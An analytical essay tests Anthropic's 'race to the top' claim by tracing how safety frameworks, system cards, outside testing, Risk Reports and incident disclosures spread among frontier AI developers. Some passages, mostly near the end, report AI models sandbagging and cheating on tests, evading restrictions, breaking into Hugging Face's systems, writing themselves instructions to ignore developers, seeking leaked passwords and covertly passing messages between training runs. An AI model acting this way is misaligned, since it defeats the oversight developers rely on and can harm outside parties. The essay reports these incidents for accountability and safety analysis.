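# Do careful frontier AI developers pull industry safety norms upward? The evidence

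## The claim that careful developers raise industry standards, and how to test it

A frontier developer is a company whose AI models are at or near the most capable available. Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, is one. Seven former OpenAI employees, led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded it in 2021, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*. Its main American rivals are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Google; and SpaceX, the rocket company that owns the AI developer xAI. When Anthropic filed for a stock market listing in June 2026, Axios, in *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), placed it ahead of OpenAI and SpaceX but said the lead could be short-lived given Google's spending plans.

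Anthropic calls itself a safety company, yet it builds the technology whose dangers it warns about. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends this partly by its effect on other companies. He argues that a careful developer that still competes shows that companies can take care without falling behind, and makes rivals look bad if they don't. Amodei calls this a "race to the top," in which one company's higher safety standard leads rivals to raise theirs. In a race to the bottom, companies cut safety work to avoid falling behind. Fortune (2025) reported the contrast in similar terms, along with Amodei's point that Anthropic had published the first policy of its kind and hoped others would follow.

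Amodei made the claim publicly in October 2026, in a reply on X to Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer at the advocacy group Encode AI. Calvin had listed nine complaints about Anthropic, including its huge computing deals, a weakened safety policy and a leaked draft bill that would have overridden significant parts of state AI law. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprinted the reply, in which Amodei wrote that the strategy had always been the race to the top, and that by showing how to build the technology responsibly, "we can raise the bar for the entire industry". He conceded that Anthropic could have handled some of Calvin's points better, and responded with a list of nine decisions that he said had cost the company commercially (Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*, The Next Web).

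Calvin's nine points and Amodei's nine points are all about what Anthropic did, whereas the race to the top is a claim about what OpenAI, Google and other developers did in response. Anthropic could sacrifice a lot for caution without any rival following, or behave rather badly while its earlier ideas continued to spread.

### How the claim has changed

Amodei writes "always", but the claim has shifted since 2023, and the shift matters for anyone who wants to test it.

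In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a safety framework, meaning a company's published policy on how it tests for and limits catastrophic risks from its models. The RSP sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. A model moved up when it reached a capability threshold, a degree of dangerous ability that calls for stronger safeguards. Level 3, for instance, covered models that substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse beyond what a search engine or a textbook allows, or that show low-level autonomous abilities. If Anthropic could not meet the safety requirements in time, the policy implied a temporary pause in training.

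That pause gives a company that keeps the rule a commercial reason to solve the safety problem, because it cannot train its next, more profitable model until it does. Anthropic hoped that if other frontier developers adopted the same standard, a "race to the top" might result. In this version, the race starts after everyone has adopted the standard. Anthropic said little about why rivals would adopt it, beyond hoping that its policy would be a useful inspiration.

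In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, from late 2024, Amodei uses interpretability, research that tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings, to illustrate how a careful developer can influence others. He says Anthropic funded this work for three or four years without any commercial use for it. Other companies then took it up, he says, some because it inspired them and some because they didn't want to look irresponsible. He also asked new recruits to tell the employers they had turned down why they chose Anthropic. He acknowledges that Anthropic loses its advantage when others copy it and must then find something new to do.

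Amodei gave the fullest statement of this claim in November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He argues that other companies can adopt safety techniques once Anthropic publishes them. He also argues that responsible practices attract talent, which leads companies that lose recruits to match those practices, and that detailed public analysis of risk improves society's oversight of the industry. He denies that this means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He admits that a company in the lead has more influence on the others but also speeds up the field. An early outside account, *My understanding of Anthropic strategy*, had made a similar point, saying that the plan is worthwhile only if progress on making AI systems safe, together with good influence on the field's norms, outweighs the harm of reaching dangerous capabilities sooner.

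The recruiting story is the most concrete mechanism in the essay, but it is weak evidence. Amodei says that "almost without fail" other companies become much more interested in a practice once a few candidates have mentioned it. He names no company and gives no dates, and "interested" could mean a new research team or a new line in the recruiting pitch. The story is still quite useful as a hypothesis. If copying depends on reputation with recruits, customers and journalists, then practices those people can see, such as published policies and system cards, should spread fastest. A system card is the document a company publishes with a model to report its safety tests and known risks. The security around a model's files, or the rigour of a test that nobody outside will check, should spread slowly, if at all.

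### The four-part theory of change

In February 2026, alongside the third version of the RSP, Anthropic (2026) explained how it had expected the original policy to do good and assessed how well it had worked. The race to the top was one of four mechanisms.

One mechanism was internal. By making safeguards a condition of training and launching models, the policy was supposed to push Anthropic's staff to build them faster. Anthropic counts this as a success. To meet its Level 3 standard, it developed classifiers that filter what users type and what the model answers, to block content that could help with chemical or biological weapons. It switched on the Level 3 safeguards in May 2025. This mechanism doesn't involve rivals, but it matters to the larger claim because if a policy doesn't constrain the company that wrote it, rivals can copy only its text.

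Anthropic also hoped that announcing the RSP would start a race to the top, prompting other companies to adopt similar policies that might become voluntary standards or law. It counts this as a success too. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted "broadly similar frameworks" within a few months, some companies built comparable bioweapon filters, and governments in California, New York and the European Union have started requiring developers to publish frameworks.

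By Anthropic's own account, the remaining two mechanisms have mostly failed. The first was building consensus about risk. When a model reached a capability threshold, Anthropic would apply its safeguards and use the evidence to persuade other developers and governments to act. But it proved hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic's models pass most of the quick biology tests, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but those tests are not enough to show that the risk is high. A long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported was also ambiguous, partly because stronger models had arrived before it ended. The second mechanism was later coordination with governments on safeguards too demanding for one company, such as stopping misuse by state-level actors. Governments have moved slowly, and Anthropic describes a policy climate that now favours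 competitiveness.

Anthropic's admission that two of its own hopes failed deserves some trust, but its claim about rivals calls for more caution. It says without qualification that its policy "did encourage" other companies, but its evidence is that they later adopted "broadly" or "somewhat" similar frameworks.

### Five questions

To get from "they came afterwards" to a verdict, one has to take a single practice at a time and ask:

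1. Did rivals adopt it?
2. Did they do so after the careful developer, and soon?
3. Is the content as strong?
4. Do they act on it?
5. Would it have happened anyway?

Measuring adoption requires counting every company in the field, including those that did nothing. Adler (2025), in the newsletter Clear-Eyed AI, warned against relying on a race to the top and argued for minimum safety practices that would "lift up the floor". If two rivals adopt a practice and a third ignores it, Amodei's claim is partly right, but the public may be no safer, because the third company's model could still cause harm.

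Timing rules out some claims of influence, because a rival that published first did not copy. How quickly a rival could follow depends on the practice, since a company can write a policy in a few months but needs longer to hire a research team. Dubach (2026), in *Two Anthropics*, suggests comparing the speed at which rivals adopt safety practices with the speed at which new capabilities spread. That seems fair, because if companies can match a rival's new model within months but need years to match its safety policy, they can hardly blame the delay on being slow to notice. Dubach judges that the evidence up to May 2026 leans towards capabilities spreading faster, but does not measure either speed.

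Two frameworks can use the same terms, such as thresholds and safeguards, but differ in strength because only one includes a pause commitment, a promise to stop training or release if the required safeguards are not ready. These frameworks also consist of "if-then" promises, which require nothing of a company until the "if" condition is met. The fourth question therefore needs evidence of conduct, such as a test that a company ran on time or a safeguard that it activated when a model crossed a threshold.

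The last question is the hardest because nobody can observe the years since 2023 without Anthropic. The available evidence is informed judgement, which does not divide neatly between the company's supporters and critics. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) calls that strategy "deeply flawed" but credits Anthropic with having "probably counterfactually improved some of the safety practices of its competitors", meaning compared with a world in which Anthropic had not acted. A critic's concession is stronger evidence than the company's own word, but "probably" and "some" leave both the existence and the extent of the effect uncertain.

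### Copying, shared pressure and coincidence

Suppose Company A announces in March that it will not sell a model until outside chemists have spent ten days trying to get poison recipes out of it. Under its rule, a model fails if it gives more than four usable recipes in a hundred attempts. By December, companies B and C also have rules on poison testing.

If company B imitated company A, B's rule should appear after A's, by roughly the time it takes to read one rule and draft another. It should also contain A's arbitrary choices, such as ten days and four in a hundred, which two companies are unlikely to choose independently. A company that does not compete with A for staff or customers may well have no rule at all.

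Companies may also act alike because of a common cause, an outside pressure, without one copying another. Suppose that in January a government told all three to bring a poison-testing rule to a summit in December. B and C would then publish even without A, and their dates should fall just before the summit, whatever A did in March. Their rules should follow the government's list and should not include A's ten days.

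If the companies invented their rules independently, each would have written one after finding that its own model gave out dangerous chemical recipes. The timing would then depend on each company's models, so C would publish late if its models were a year behind, and B may have an unpublished draft from February. The rules would also differ in design because different people solved the problem. For example, C might test its model with automated attacks, while A used chemists.

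Influence is harder to trace in real cases such as the RSP. In 2023 Anthropic credited ARC Evals, an outside group that tests AI models, with originating the broader responsible-scaling framework that inspired its own. It also noted that its Level 2 measures overlapped significantly with commitments it had recently made to the White House. In October 2023, a month after the RSP, the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology listed best practices for responsible capability scaling, and *Responsible Scaling*, by Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues, later assessed Anthropic's policy against them. Rivals that wrote frameworks over the following months could therefore draw on several sources besides Anthropic, including ARC Evals, which had influenced Anthropic too. Dubach points out that the shared features of the OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic frameworks may reflect parallel development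 under similar regulatory pressure. Resemblance alone cannot settle whether they do, but early drafts, the order of events and shared oddities of wording sometimes can.

If the government in the example wrote its list after reading A's rule, then B is copying A indirectly, which would support Anthropic's case. Anthropic makes this kind of claim about the new laws on safety frameworks, which it says the RSP helped to inform. So even when a law explains a rival's conduct, who shaped the law is still an open question.

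### What would count against the claim

Dubach also remarks that the race-to-the-top claim "is harder to falsify than it looks". A defender can treat every similarity as influence and every delay as a matter of time, so it helps to say in advance what would count against the claim. Rivals might adopt nothing until a law compels them, adopt the form of a practice without its promises, or drop the practice once competition tightens. They might also use the careful company's restraint to win customers from it. Amodei gave an example in his reply to Calvin, saying that rivals sometimes sell against Anthropic because its biological safeguards are so strict, as Constantin reported. Anthropic also says that some companies built similar filters. Both can be true, but the sales tactic is still an example of market pressure toward weaker safeguards.

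The result most damaging to the claim would be the careful developer lowering its own standard. In a race to the top, followers should close the gap by rising to the leader's standard. The leader has moved toward the followers at least once, when the third version of Anthropic's RSP changed the pause commitment in the earlier policy, as Williams and Freund describe in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. How much this counts against the claim depends on the reason. Dropping a rule because it proved useless is compatible with the claim, but dropping it because no other company would accept the same burden shows that the pull was too weak where it mattered most. Anthropic gave reasons of both kinds, saying that thresholds were blurry and that requirements were too hard to meet alone.

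Escape clauses, which let a company relax its safeguards if competitors do not match them, deserve particular attention for the same reason. By adopting one, a company specifies in advance the conditions under which its rivals will set its standard. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July 2026 has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

If Anthropic's example is strong enough to raise standards at other companies, its retreats should lower them too. If rivals loosen their frameworks soon after February 2026, and in similar terms, that would be good evidence that Anthropic sets norms for the industry, but it would also count against the conclusion Amodei draws from that influence.

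## How published safety frameworks spread from company to company

Safety frameworks are the easiest place to check for a race to the top because companies publish them, usually with a date. Anthropic cites them as its main evidence that rivals followed its lead.

### One threshold followed through

Anthropic's RSP from May 2025 to February 2026 had a threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A model reached it once it could "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain one of these weapons and use it. The wording comes from METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares company frameworks side by side. METR is a testing group formerly called ARC Evals.

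Nobody can measure that ability directly, so Anthropic uses indirect tests. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it ran trials to measure how much the model helped novices, tested how far it could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on LAB-Bench, a public biology benchmark.

A model that crosses the threshold needs protection against both misuse and theft. Anthropic uses classifiers to stop customers from getting weapons help from the model. The developer must also stop thieves from copying the model's weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who has them can run the model without the classifiers.

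ARC Evals argued in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) that a developer that can protect a model's weights but can't block misuse should not release the model at all, even to its own staff. A developer that can block misuse but can't protect the weights should secure them as well as it can, and build no more models with the same dangerous ability until its security has caught up.

In practice, it can be hard to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic could not tell in May 2025 and applied its stronger safeguards as a precaution. OpenAI reports in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that it has also treated models as past a threshold when it could not rule that out. This approach is somewhat stricter than a literal reading of "significantly help" would require.

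### Who published, and when

Anthropic published its safety policy on 19 September 2023. Five weeks later OpenAI (2023) announced that it was writing a "Preparedness Framework", which it released that December. Google DeepMind published its own framework on 17 May 2024. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) described it as exploratory and said DeepMind aimed to have it fully working by early 2025.

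On 21 May 2024, four days after DeepMind's announcement, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Sixteen companies signed, including firms from the United States, China, Europe and the Middle East. Each promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, in France, according to the UK Government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The companies would define thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable and explain how they would keep their models below them. "In the extreme", they would not develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguard could keep its risks below the thresholds. The pledges are voluntary, and companies may withhold commercially sensitive details.

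By 8 February 2025, days before the French summit, METR's list of published frameworks included those of Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates. By December 2025, METR counted twelve frameworks.

| Company | Framework published | Months after Anthropic | Before or after Seoul | METR's elements (of nine) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19 September 2023 | 0 | before | 9 |
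| OpenAI | December 2023 | 3 | before | 9 |
| Google DeepMind | 17 May 2024 | 8 | before, by four days | 9 |
| Magic | by August 2024 | at most 11 | after | 7 |
| Meta | by February 2025 | at most 17 | after | 9 |
| Microsoft | by February 2025 | at most 17 | after | 9 |
| G42 | by February 2025 | at most 17 | after | 9 |
| Amazon | by February 2025 | at most 17 | after | 8 |
| xAI | by February 2025 | at most 17 | after | 6 |
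| Nvidia | by March 2025 | at most 18 | after | 5 |
| Cohere | by March 2025 | at most 18 | after | 4 |
| Naver | by December 2025 | at most 27 | after | 5 |

"By" before a date means METR had recorded the framework by then, so the true lag may be shorter. The last column counts the common elements, such as capability thresholds and conditions for halting development, that METR found in each framework in December 2025.

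Two rivals published frameworks in the eight months between Anthropic's policy and the Seoul summit, and at least six more companies did so in roughly the nine months after the summit. Thirteen of the sixteen signatories had no framework when they came to Seoul, and seven of those thirteen had one by the end of 2025. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the six that still had none included France's Mistral and China's Zhipu. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, but METR counts neither as a framework for severe risks.

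The spread to new companies then seems to have stopped, at least for a while. In March 2026 Williams and Freund still counted eleven companies besides Anthropic with published frameworks. Companies that already had frameworks kept revising and adding to them. Anthropic's policy went from version 3.0 to 3.4 within months. In May 2026 OpenAI added its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet new laws in California and the European Union, but kept its Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

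### What the frameworks share

METR splits a framework into nine elements. All twelve companies describe safeguards for released models, some form of oversight, and a way of updating the policy. All but Naver, a South Korean internet company, also cover the security of model weights.

Fewer frameworks include the elements that would constrain the company. Nine set capability thresholds, nine give conditions for halting a release, and eight give conditions for halting development. Only seven commit to testing models hard enough to bring out their full abilities, which matters because a weak test can make a dangerous model appear to fall below its threshold. Cohere's framework has four of the nine elements and no conditions for halting release or development.

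METR drew up its list of nine elements in August 2024 from what the Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind policies had in common, so those three were bound to get perfect scores. Only the later frameworks can test whether the elements spread, and the results are mixed. Meta, Microsoft and G42 have all nine, while the other six each lack at least one.

METR also counts an element as present however weak it is. The companies' danger thresholds for biological weapons, for example, vary in precision. OpenAI's "High" threshold is meaningful help to a novice in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Amazon's is a model that can coach a non-expert into reliably producing and deploying a CBRN weapon. Both are worded much like Anthropic's. Google DeepMind's is vaguer because someone has to estimate whether the help leads to additional expected harm "at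 severe scale".

xAI does something different. It built an internal benchmark of harmless and restricted biology and chemistry questions with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and it will release a model if the model answers fewer than one in twenty of the restricted ones. It also has a benchmark for honesty, on which a model may lie in just under half the cases and still pass. METR singles out xAI and Magic, a small company that makes coding models, for leaning heavily on benchmark numbers of this kind.

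One advantage of xAI's approach is that "one in twenty" leaves a company much less room for interpretation than "significantly help" does. But the biology number measures how often the finished model refuses, whereas the other companies assess what the model could do for a determined person and then decide what protection that requires. A model with expert knowledge of pathogens and good refusal training would pass xAI's test, and if someone then got around the refusals, the test would not have shown how much dangerous knowledge they could reach.

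The frameworks cover different risks. Cohere's deals with malware, child sexual exploitation and illegal discrimination, so it does little to address catastrophic risk. OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon followed Anthropic in publishing frameworks but went further on cyberattacks. They all set thresholds, while Anthropic only listed cyber operations as something to investigate, then removed the references in version 3.0. Anthropic's phrase "broadly similar frameworks" is fair for OpenAI and DeepMind, but applied to all twelve companies it would hide large differences. The overall standard is also low. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) calculated that a company combining the best current practice of all its peers would score 54%, triple the median.

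### Anthropic, METR or the summits?

Anthropic published the first safety framework, so the timing is at least consistent with other companies having imitated it. But two other causes also fit the timing, and there is more evidence for them.

The idea came from ARC Evals, as Anthropic acknowledged at the time, although the group published its own proposal a week after Anthropic's policy. ARC Evals credited Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, with much of the intellectual content, and Holden Karnofsky and Chris Painter with help on framing and language. Karnofsky later joined Anthropic and led the work on version 3.0 of the RSP. The proposal had five parts: limits on dangerous abilities, protections, evaluations, a response if protections fall short, and accountability. It also said a developer could continue if reckless rivals were racing ahead, provided it told its staff, its board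 and the government that its work was no longer safe.

ARC Evals was also promoting the idea well beyond Anthropic. It wrote that it had been consulting "several parties" and hoped more than one developer would adopt a reasonably strong policy within a few months, which is more or less what happened. A second adopter by the end of 2023 would therefore be expected either if Anthropic's example worked or if ARC Evals was simply a good advocate.

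The best evidence for Anthropic's account comes from OpenAI. In October 2023, OpenAI said it would not call its own policy a Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) because better algorithms can make a model's abilities jump without any increase in scale. A company doesn't justify avoiding a label unless people expect it to use the label, so OpenAI was plainly writing with the RSP in mind. It is harder to tell whether OpenAI was responding to Anthropic or to ARC Evals, because the name belonged to ARC Evals as much as to Anthropic.

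OpenAI could also have come to the idea in other ways. It had given the Alignment Research Center, from which ARC Evals took its name, early access to GPT-4 to test whether the model could copy itself and gather resources. ARC Evals called this "autonomous replication and adaptation", and OpenAI used the same phrase when it listed the risks its new Preparedness team would track. Anthropic's announcement had instead referred to "low-level autonomous capabilities". OpenAI and Microsoft, both rivals of Anthropic, also already ran a joint Deployment Safety Board, which had reviewed GPT-4 and had to approve the release of any model above a certain capability threshold. The board had no say over whether to train a model.

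OpenAI has since said that its *Frontier Governance Framework* "draws on the proposal for Responsible Scaling Policies first introduced by METR", along with industry best practices. Those practices may include Anthropic's. Companies have little reason to praise competitors, so the omission of Anthropic is only weak evidence that it had no influence. OpenAI had no need to credit METR, however, so the credit is some evidence of METR's influence.

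The second rival explanation is that governments asked for these policies. In September 2023, the same month Anthropic published its policy, Britain's Technology Secretary, Michelle Donelan, asked leading AI companies to publish their safety policies before a November summit at Bletchley Park. According to the UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, six did so on 27 October. OpenAI wrote its October statement for that summit, so the deadline explains when it announced its framework, but not why it finished one by December.

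The British request covered nine areas, and "responsible capability scaling" came first. The UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) describes this as assessing the risks, setting thresholds in advance, committing to specific safeguards at each threshold, and preparing to pause if the safeguards are not ready, all with internal accountability and outside checks. The Seoul commitments follow nearly the same steps in nearly the same order. Four of the five parts of the ARC Evals proposal have an obvious counterpart in the British list, and the fifth, evaluation, is the main content of its risk assessments. These similarities strongly suggest that one design passed from ARC Evals to the British government and then to the sixteen companies that made the Seoul commitments.

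DeepMind's framework fits this route better than it fits imitation of Anthropic. Dragan and colleagues wrote that it "follows the emerging approach of Responsible Capability Scaling", which is the British government's term, and they did not mention Anthropic. The framework came out eight months after Anthropic's RSP and four days before the Seoul summit, which would explain the timing. Semafor's *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models* reported that the company was due to discuss it there. DeepMind also said the framework built on its own research into testing for dangerous abilities, which is probably true as well and would explain much of the content.

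The case for a common cause is even stronger for the companies that published after Seoul. They had signed a pledge with a deadline, and at least five had published by the eve of that deadline. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025), also timed for the French summit, presented the company's Preparedness Framework as progress on the Bletchley and Seoul commitments, although OpenAI had published the framework five months before Seoul. This shows how strongly the summits had come to frame the subject. The summits explain Magic's policy less well, because Magic was not among the sixteen signatories and still had a policy within about three months of Seoul.

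Shared distinctive wording could still be evidence of direct copying, but the examples don't all lead back to Anthropic. In the passages METR quotes, no other company uses Anthropic's most distinctive invention, the AI Safety Levels. Microsoft grades risks as low, medium, high or critical, and OpenAI has used the last three of those labels. Amazon's "Critical Capability Thresholds" sound like DeepMind's "Critical Capability Levels". The closest match to Anthropic is Magic, whose policy warns of "a dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective compute scaling", where Anthropic's has "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". The similarity can hardly be a coincidence, but Magic had published its policy by August 2024, and the version of Anthropic's that METR quotes dates from May 2025, so it is not clear who borrowed from whom.

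Williams and Freund, however, state flatly that "many companies modeled their frameworks on Anthropic's RSP". They track these policies closely, so their judgement deserves weight, but they don't name the companies.

Anthropic's best remaining argument is that it influenced the industry indirectly, by making it easier for the British government to recommend responsible capability scaling in October 2023. The government could describe the practice as something several companies were "already putting into action". Only Anthropic had published a complete policy, and a government finds it much easier to ask for something that exists than for something a small testing group has proposed. Anthropic welcomed the recommendation in its *Responsible Capability Scaling*, and said it had created the RSP partly because it wanted every frontier developer to adopt such a policy. But it cannot claim to have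 given officials the idea. On 26 September, one week after the RSP came out, ARC Evals could already point to a speech by Donelan and a press release from a California state senator that discussed responsible scaling.

Anthropic probably sped up the first adoptions and made it easier for the government to make its request. Without Anthropic, ARC Evals would still have had a proposal, a working relationship with OpenAI and an interested British minister. OpenAI might well have published something by early 2024 anyway. It is harder to know whether its framework would have had firm thresholds, and the answer is probably in drafts from the summer of 2023 that neither company has published.

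## Whether disclosure of tests, risks and incidents became standard

A safety framework describes what a company intends to do. To find out what it did, outsiders need its test results, its estimate of the remaining risk, an account of what went wrong, and preferably a review by an independent person with inside access. Frontier developers now disclose some of each. Anthropic was first to make only some of these disclosures, and OpenAI was first at least as often.

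### System cards

The system card grew out of the model card, which Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed in the 2018 paper *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. They wanted developers to publish a page or two with each model, giving its intended uses and how well it worked for different groups, such as a smile detector's error rates by age and sex. OpenAI widened the idea with a system card for its image generator DALL·E 2 in 2022 and a much longer one for GPT-4 in March 2023. For the GPT-4 card, more than fifty outside experts had tried to get harmful help from the model. Anthropic followed in July 2023 with a model card for Claude 2, and Google put safety results in its technical report on Gemini that December.

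Anthropic was about four months behind OpenAI in the best-known kind of disclosure. OpenAI's GPT-4 system card also came out six months before Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP).

Developers did not consistently publish safety reports when they released models and products in 2025. OpenAI launched deep research, an agent that browses the web and writes reports, at the start of February and published its system card, a safety report, more than three weeks later. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its strongest model, in March without a model card, saying the release was experimental, and published a six-page card in mid-April. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. In July, xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report.

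Each gap in disclosure drew public criticism. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, described Google's sparse model card as part of a race to the bottom on transparency, and sixty British politicians later accused Google of breaking its Seoul pledge. When xAI released Grok 4, the criticism came from employees of rival companies. Boaz Barak of OpenAI called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible", and Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the missing documentation "reckless" and a break with other major developers' practice.

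Marks could make that complaint only because most developers did publish something, which had become the norm by mid-2025. Breaking that norm had few consequences, though. None of the four products was withdrawn for lacking a card, and companies can label almost anything "experimental" or "not a frontier model". California has since legally required developers to publish a report for new frontier models.

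Similar disputes continued in 2026, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. In February Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of Gemini 3. The updated version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations after a material increase in performance. When the Midas Project, a watchdog group, asked about them, Google pointed to its tests of the older model, then said it had done more. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and Gallagher suspects that users had already been running that model.

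OpenAI did publish a card that month for GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated "High" for cybersecurity. In the introduction, OpenAI wrote that it was activating the safeguards this rating requires. On page 29, it acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard and blamed ambiguous wording in the framework. Adler and Mowshowitz thought the wording was clear. This is a worse breach than publishing a card late, but the critics caught it because OpenAI had put the evidence in the card.

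### Testing by outsiders and by a rival

Outside testing before release also began with OpenAI and Anthropic together. METR's page *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists twelve evaluations done in partnership with a developer up to September 2026. The first evaluation on the list, dated March 2023, covers both GPT-4 and Claude. Seven of the twelve concern only OpenAI models, three concern only Anthropic models, and two cover both companies. None concerns a Google model. The list is incomplete, but it hardly supports the idea that Anthropic led OpenAI to adopt outside testing.

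OpenAI says it has supported independent evaluations of early versions of its models since GPT-4. It listed the American and British AI safety institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs as its testers in a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that scores AI companies on safety.

Outside testers can get access to a model but very little time to use it. METR complained in April 2025 that it had been rushed when testing OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time*. OpenAI denied compromising on safety. METR's arrangements for testing GPT-5 that August were much better. METR used AI to review the model's written reasoning, which helped show that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose and also exposed many cases of cheating. OpenAI also answered a METR checklist designed to find out whether the results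 were misleading. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) called the exercise "a big step forward".

Anthropic's arrangements a year later look fairly similar. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR had ten business days of access with visible reasoning, scores on 212 benchmarks, a completed questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. Anthropic could edit METR's summary before it went into the system card, but METR signed off on the final text. If one company's practice influenced the other's here, the influence went from OpenAI to Anthropic, probably through METR.

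In the summer of 2025 the two companies also tested each other's models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and published the results in August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 behaved at least as well as its own models overall, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated too readily with simulated misuse, including requests about drugs and weapons. OpenAI found that Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, while its own reasoning models answered more and got more wrong. Anthropic, quoted by VentureBeat, argued for the exercise on the grounds that no single team can think of every useful test scenario.

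Each company published unflattering findings about its own products as well as its rival's, which is unusual in any industry. But the models were already on sale, so the results could not delay their release. Around the same time, Anthropic cut off another OpenAI team's access to Claude, alleging that OpenAI had broken its terms of service.

### Risk Reports

A system card accompanies the release of a single model. A Risk Report is Anthropic's assessment of the danger from all its models together, including some used only inside the company. Under the current RSP, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months. It must also publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any model it has already analysed.

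The practice began in October 2025, when Anthropic (2025) published a pilot report on sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative. It judged the risk from its summer 2025 models "very low, but not fully negligible". METR read the unredacted drafts, agreed with the conclusion and published its own account, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In February 2026 Anthropic published another such report for Claude Opus 4.6, although it had concluded that the model did not cross the threshold that would have required one. Later that month it made the reports a standing obligation.

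In its 186-page August 2026 report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low". rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company also revised its earlier judgement on known chemical and biological weapons after disclosing an eleven-month gap in its classifiers. Anthropic counts these filters among the RSP's main successes, so the admission is awkward. The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes notes on unreleased models, one apparently identified only as "Model 2", and Claude's review of the misalignment assessment.

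Mowshowitz had expected little from these reports but changed his mind. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), he wrote that, assuming Anthropic was not "silently omitting the worst of it", the company was revealing a lot of new and sometimes alarming information it did not have to disclose.

METR checked Anthropic's reasoning for concluding in February that the risk of catastrophe from AI automating research was very low. Anthropic had relied on a survey of its own staff. METR found that the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed only because evidence since the release of Opus 4.6 showed that the model could not do the research in question.

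By early December 2026, more than a year after the pilot, no rival seems to have matched the combination of a fixed schedule, an overall risk estimate and coverage of unreleased models. OpenAI comes closest. It makes its own risk assessments of internal use, as Amodei acknowledges, and in November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which explains how it isolates models during research and how it tests and monitors them when its own staff use them.

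METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is the nearest thing to an industry-wide Risk Report. For the report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not make those deployments hard to shut down.

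To get four companies to take part, METR let each withdraw without public notice until it had approved what METR could disclose about it. METR also allowed redactions, dropped some unflattering claims that were neither well supported nor central, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Those terms probably made the exercise possible, but they also mean that a careful company gets no credit over a careless one, which leaves rivals little reason to compete on safety.

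### Incident reports

OpenAI led on reporting incidents. On 20 and 21 July 2026 it published two accounts of models misbehaving. In one, an unreleased model built for very long tasks evaded restrictions during internal use. In the other, models undergoing a hacking test broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A veteran of chip testing, writing on the Foretellix CTO Blog, called both reports "unusually candid". Mowshowitz thought OpenAI's alignment methods were inadequate, but credited it with pausing the internal model to build new safeguards and describing all this in detail.

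Outside researchers prompted OpenAI's next disclosures. In September, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen published evidence of more OpenAI agents misbehaving on the public internet. OpenAI then said it was "past time" to define standards for sharing such incidents, Gizmodo reported. On 16 September it disclosed six more (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). Models had written themselves instructions to ignore developer messages, searched for leaked passwords to online services, and used an internal file store to pass messages between training runs that were supposed to be separate.

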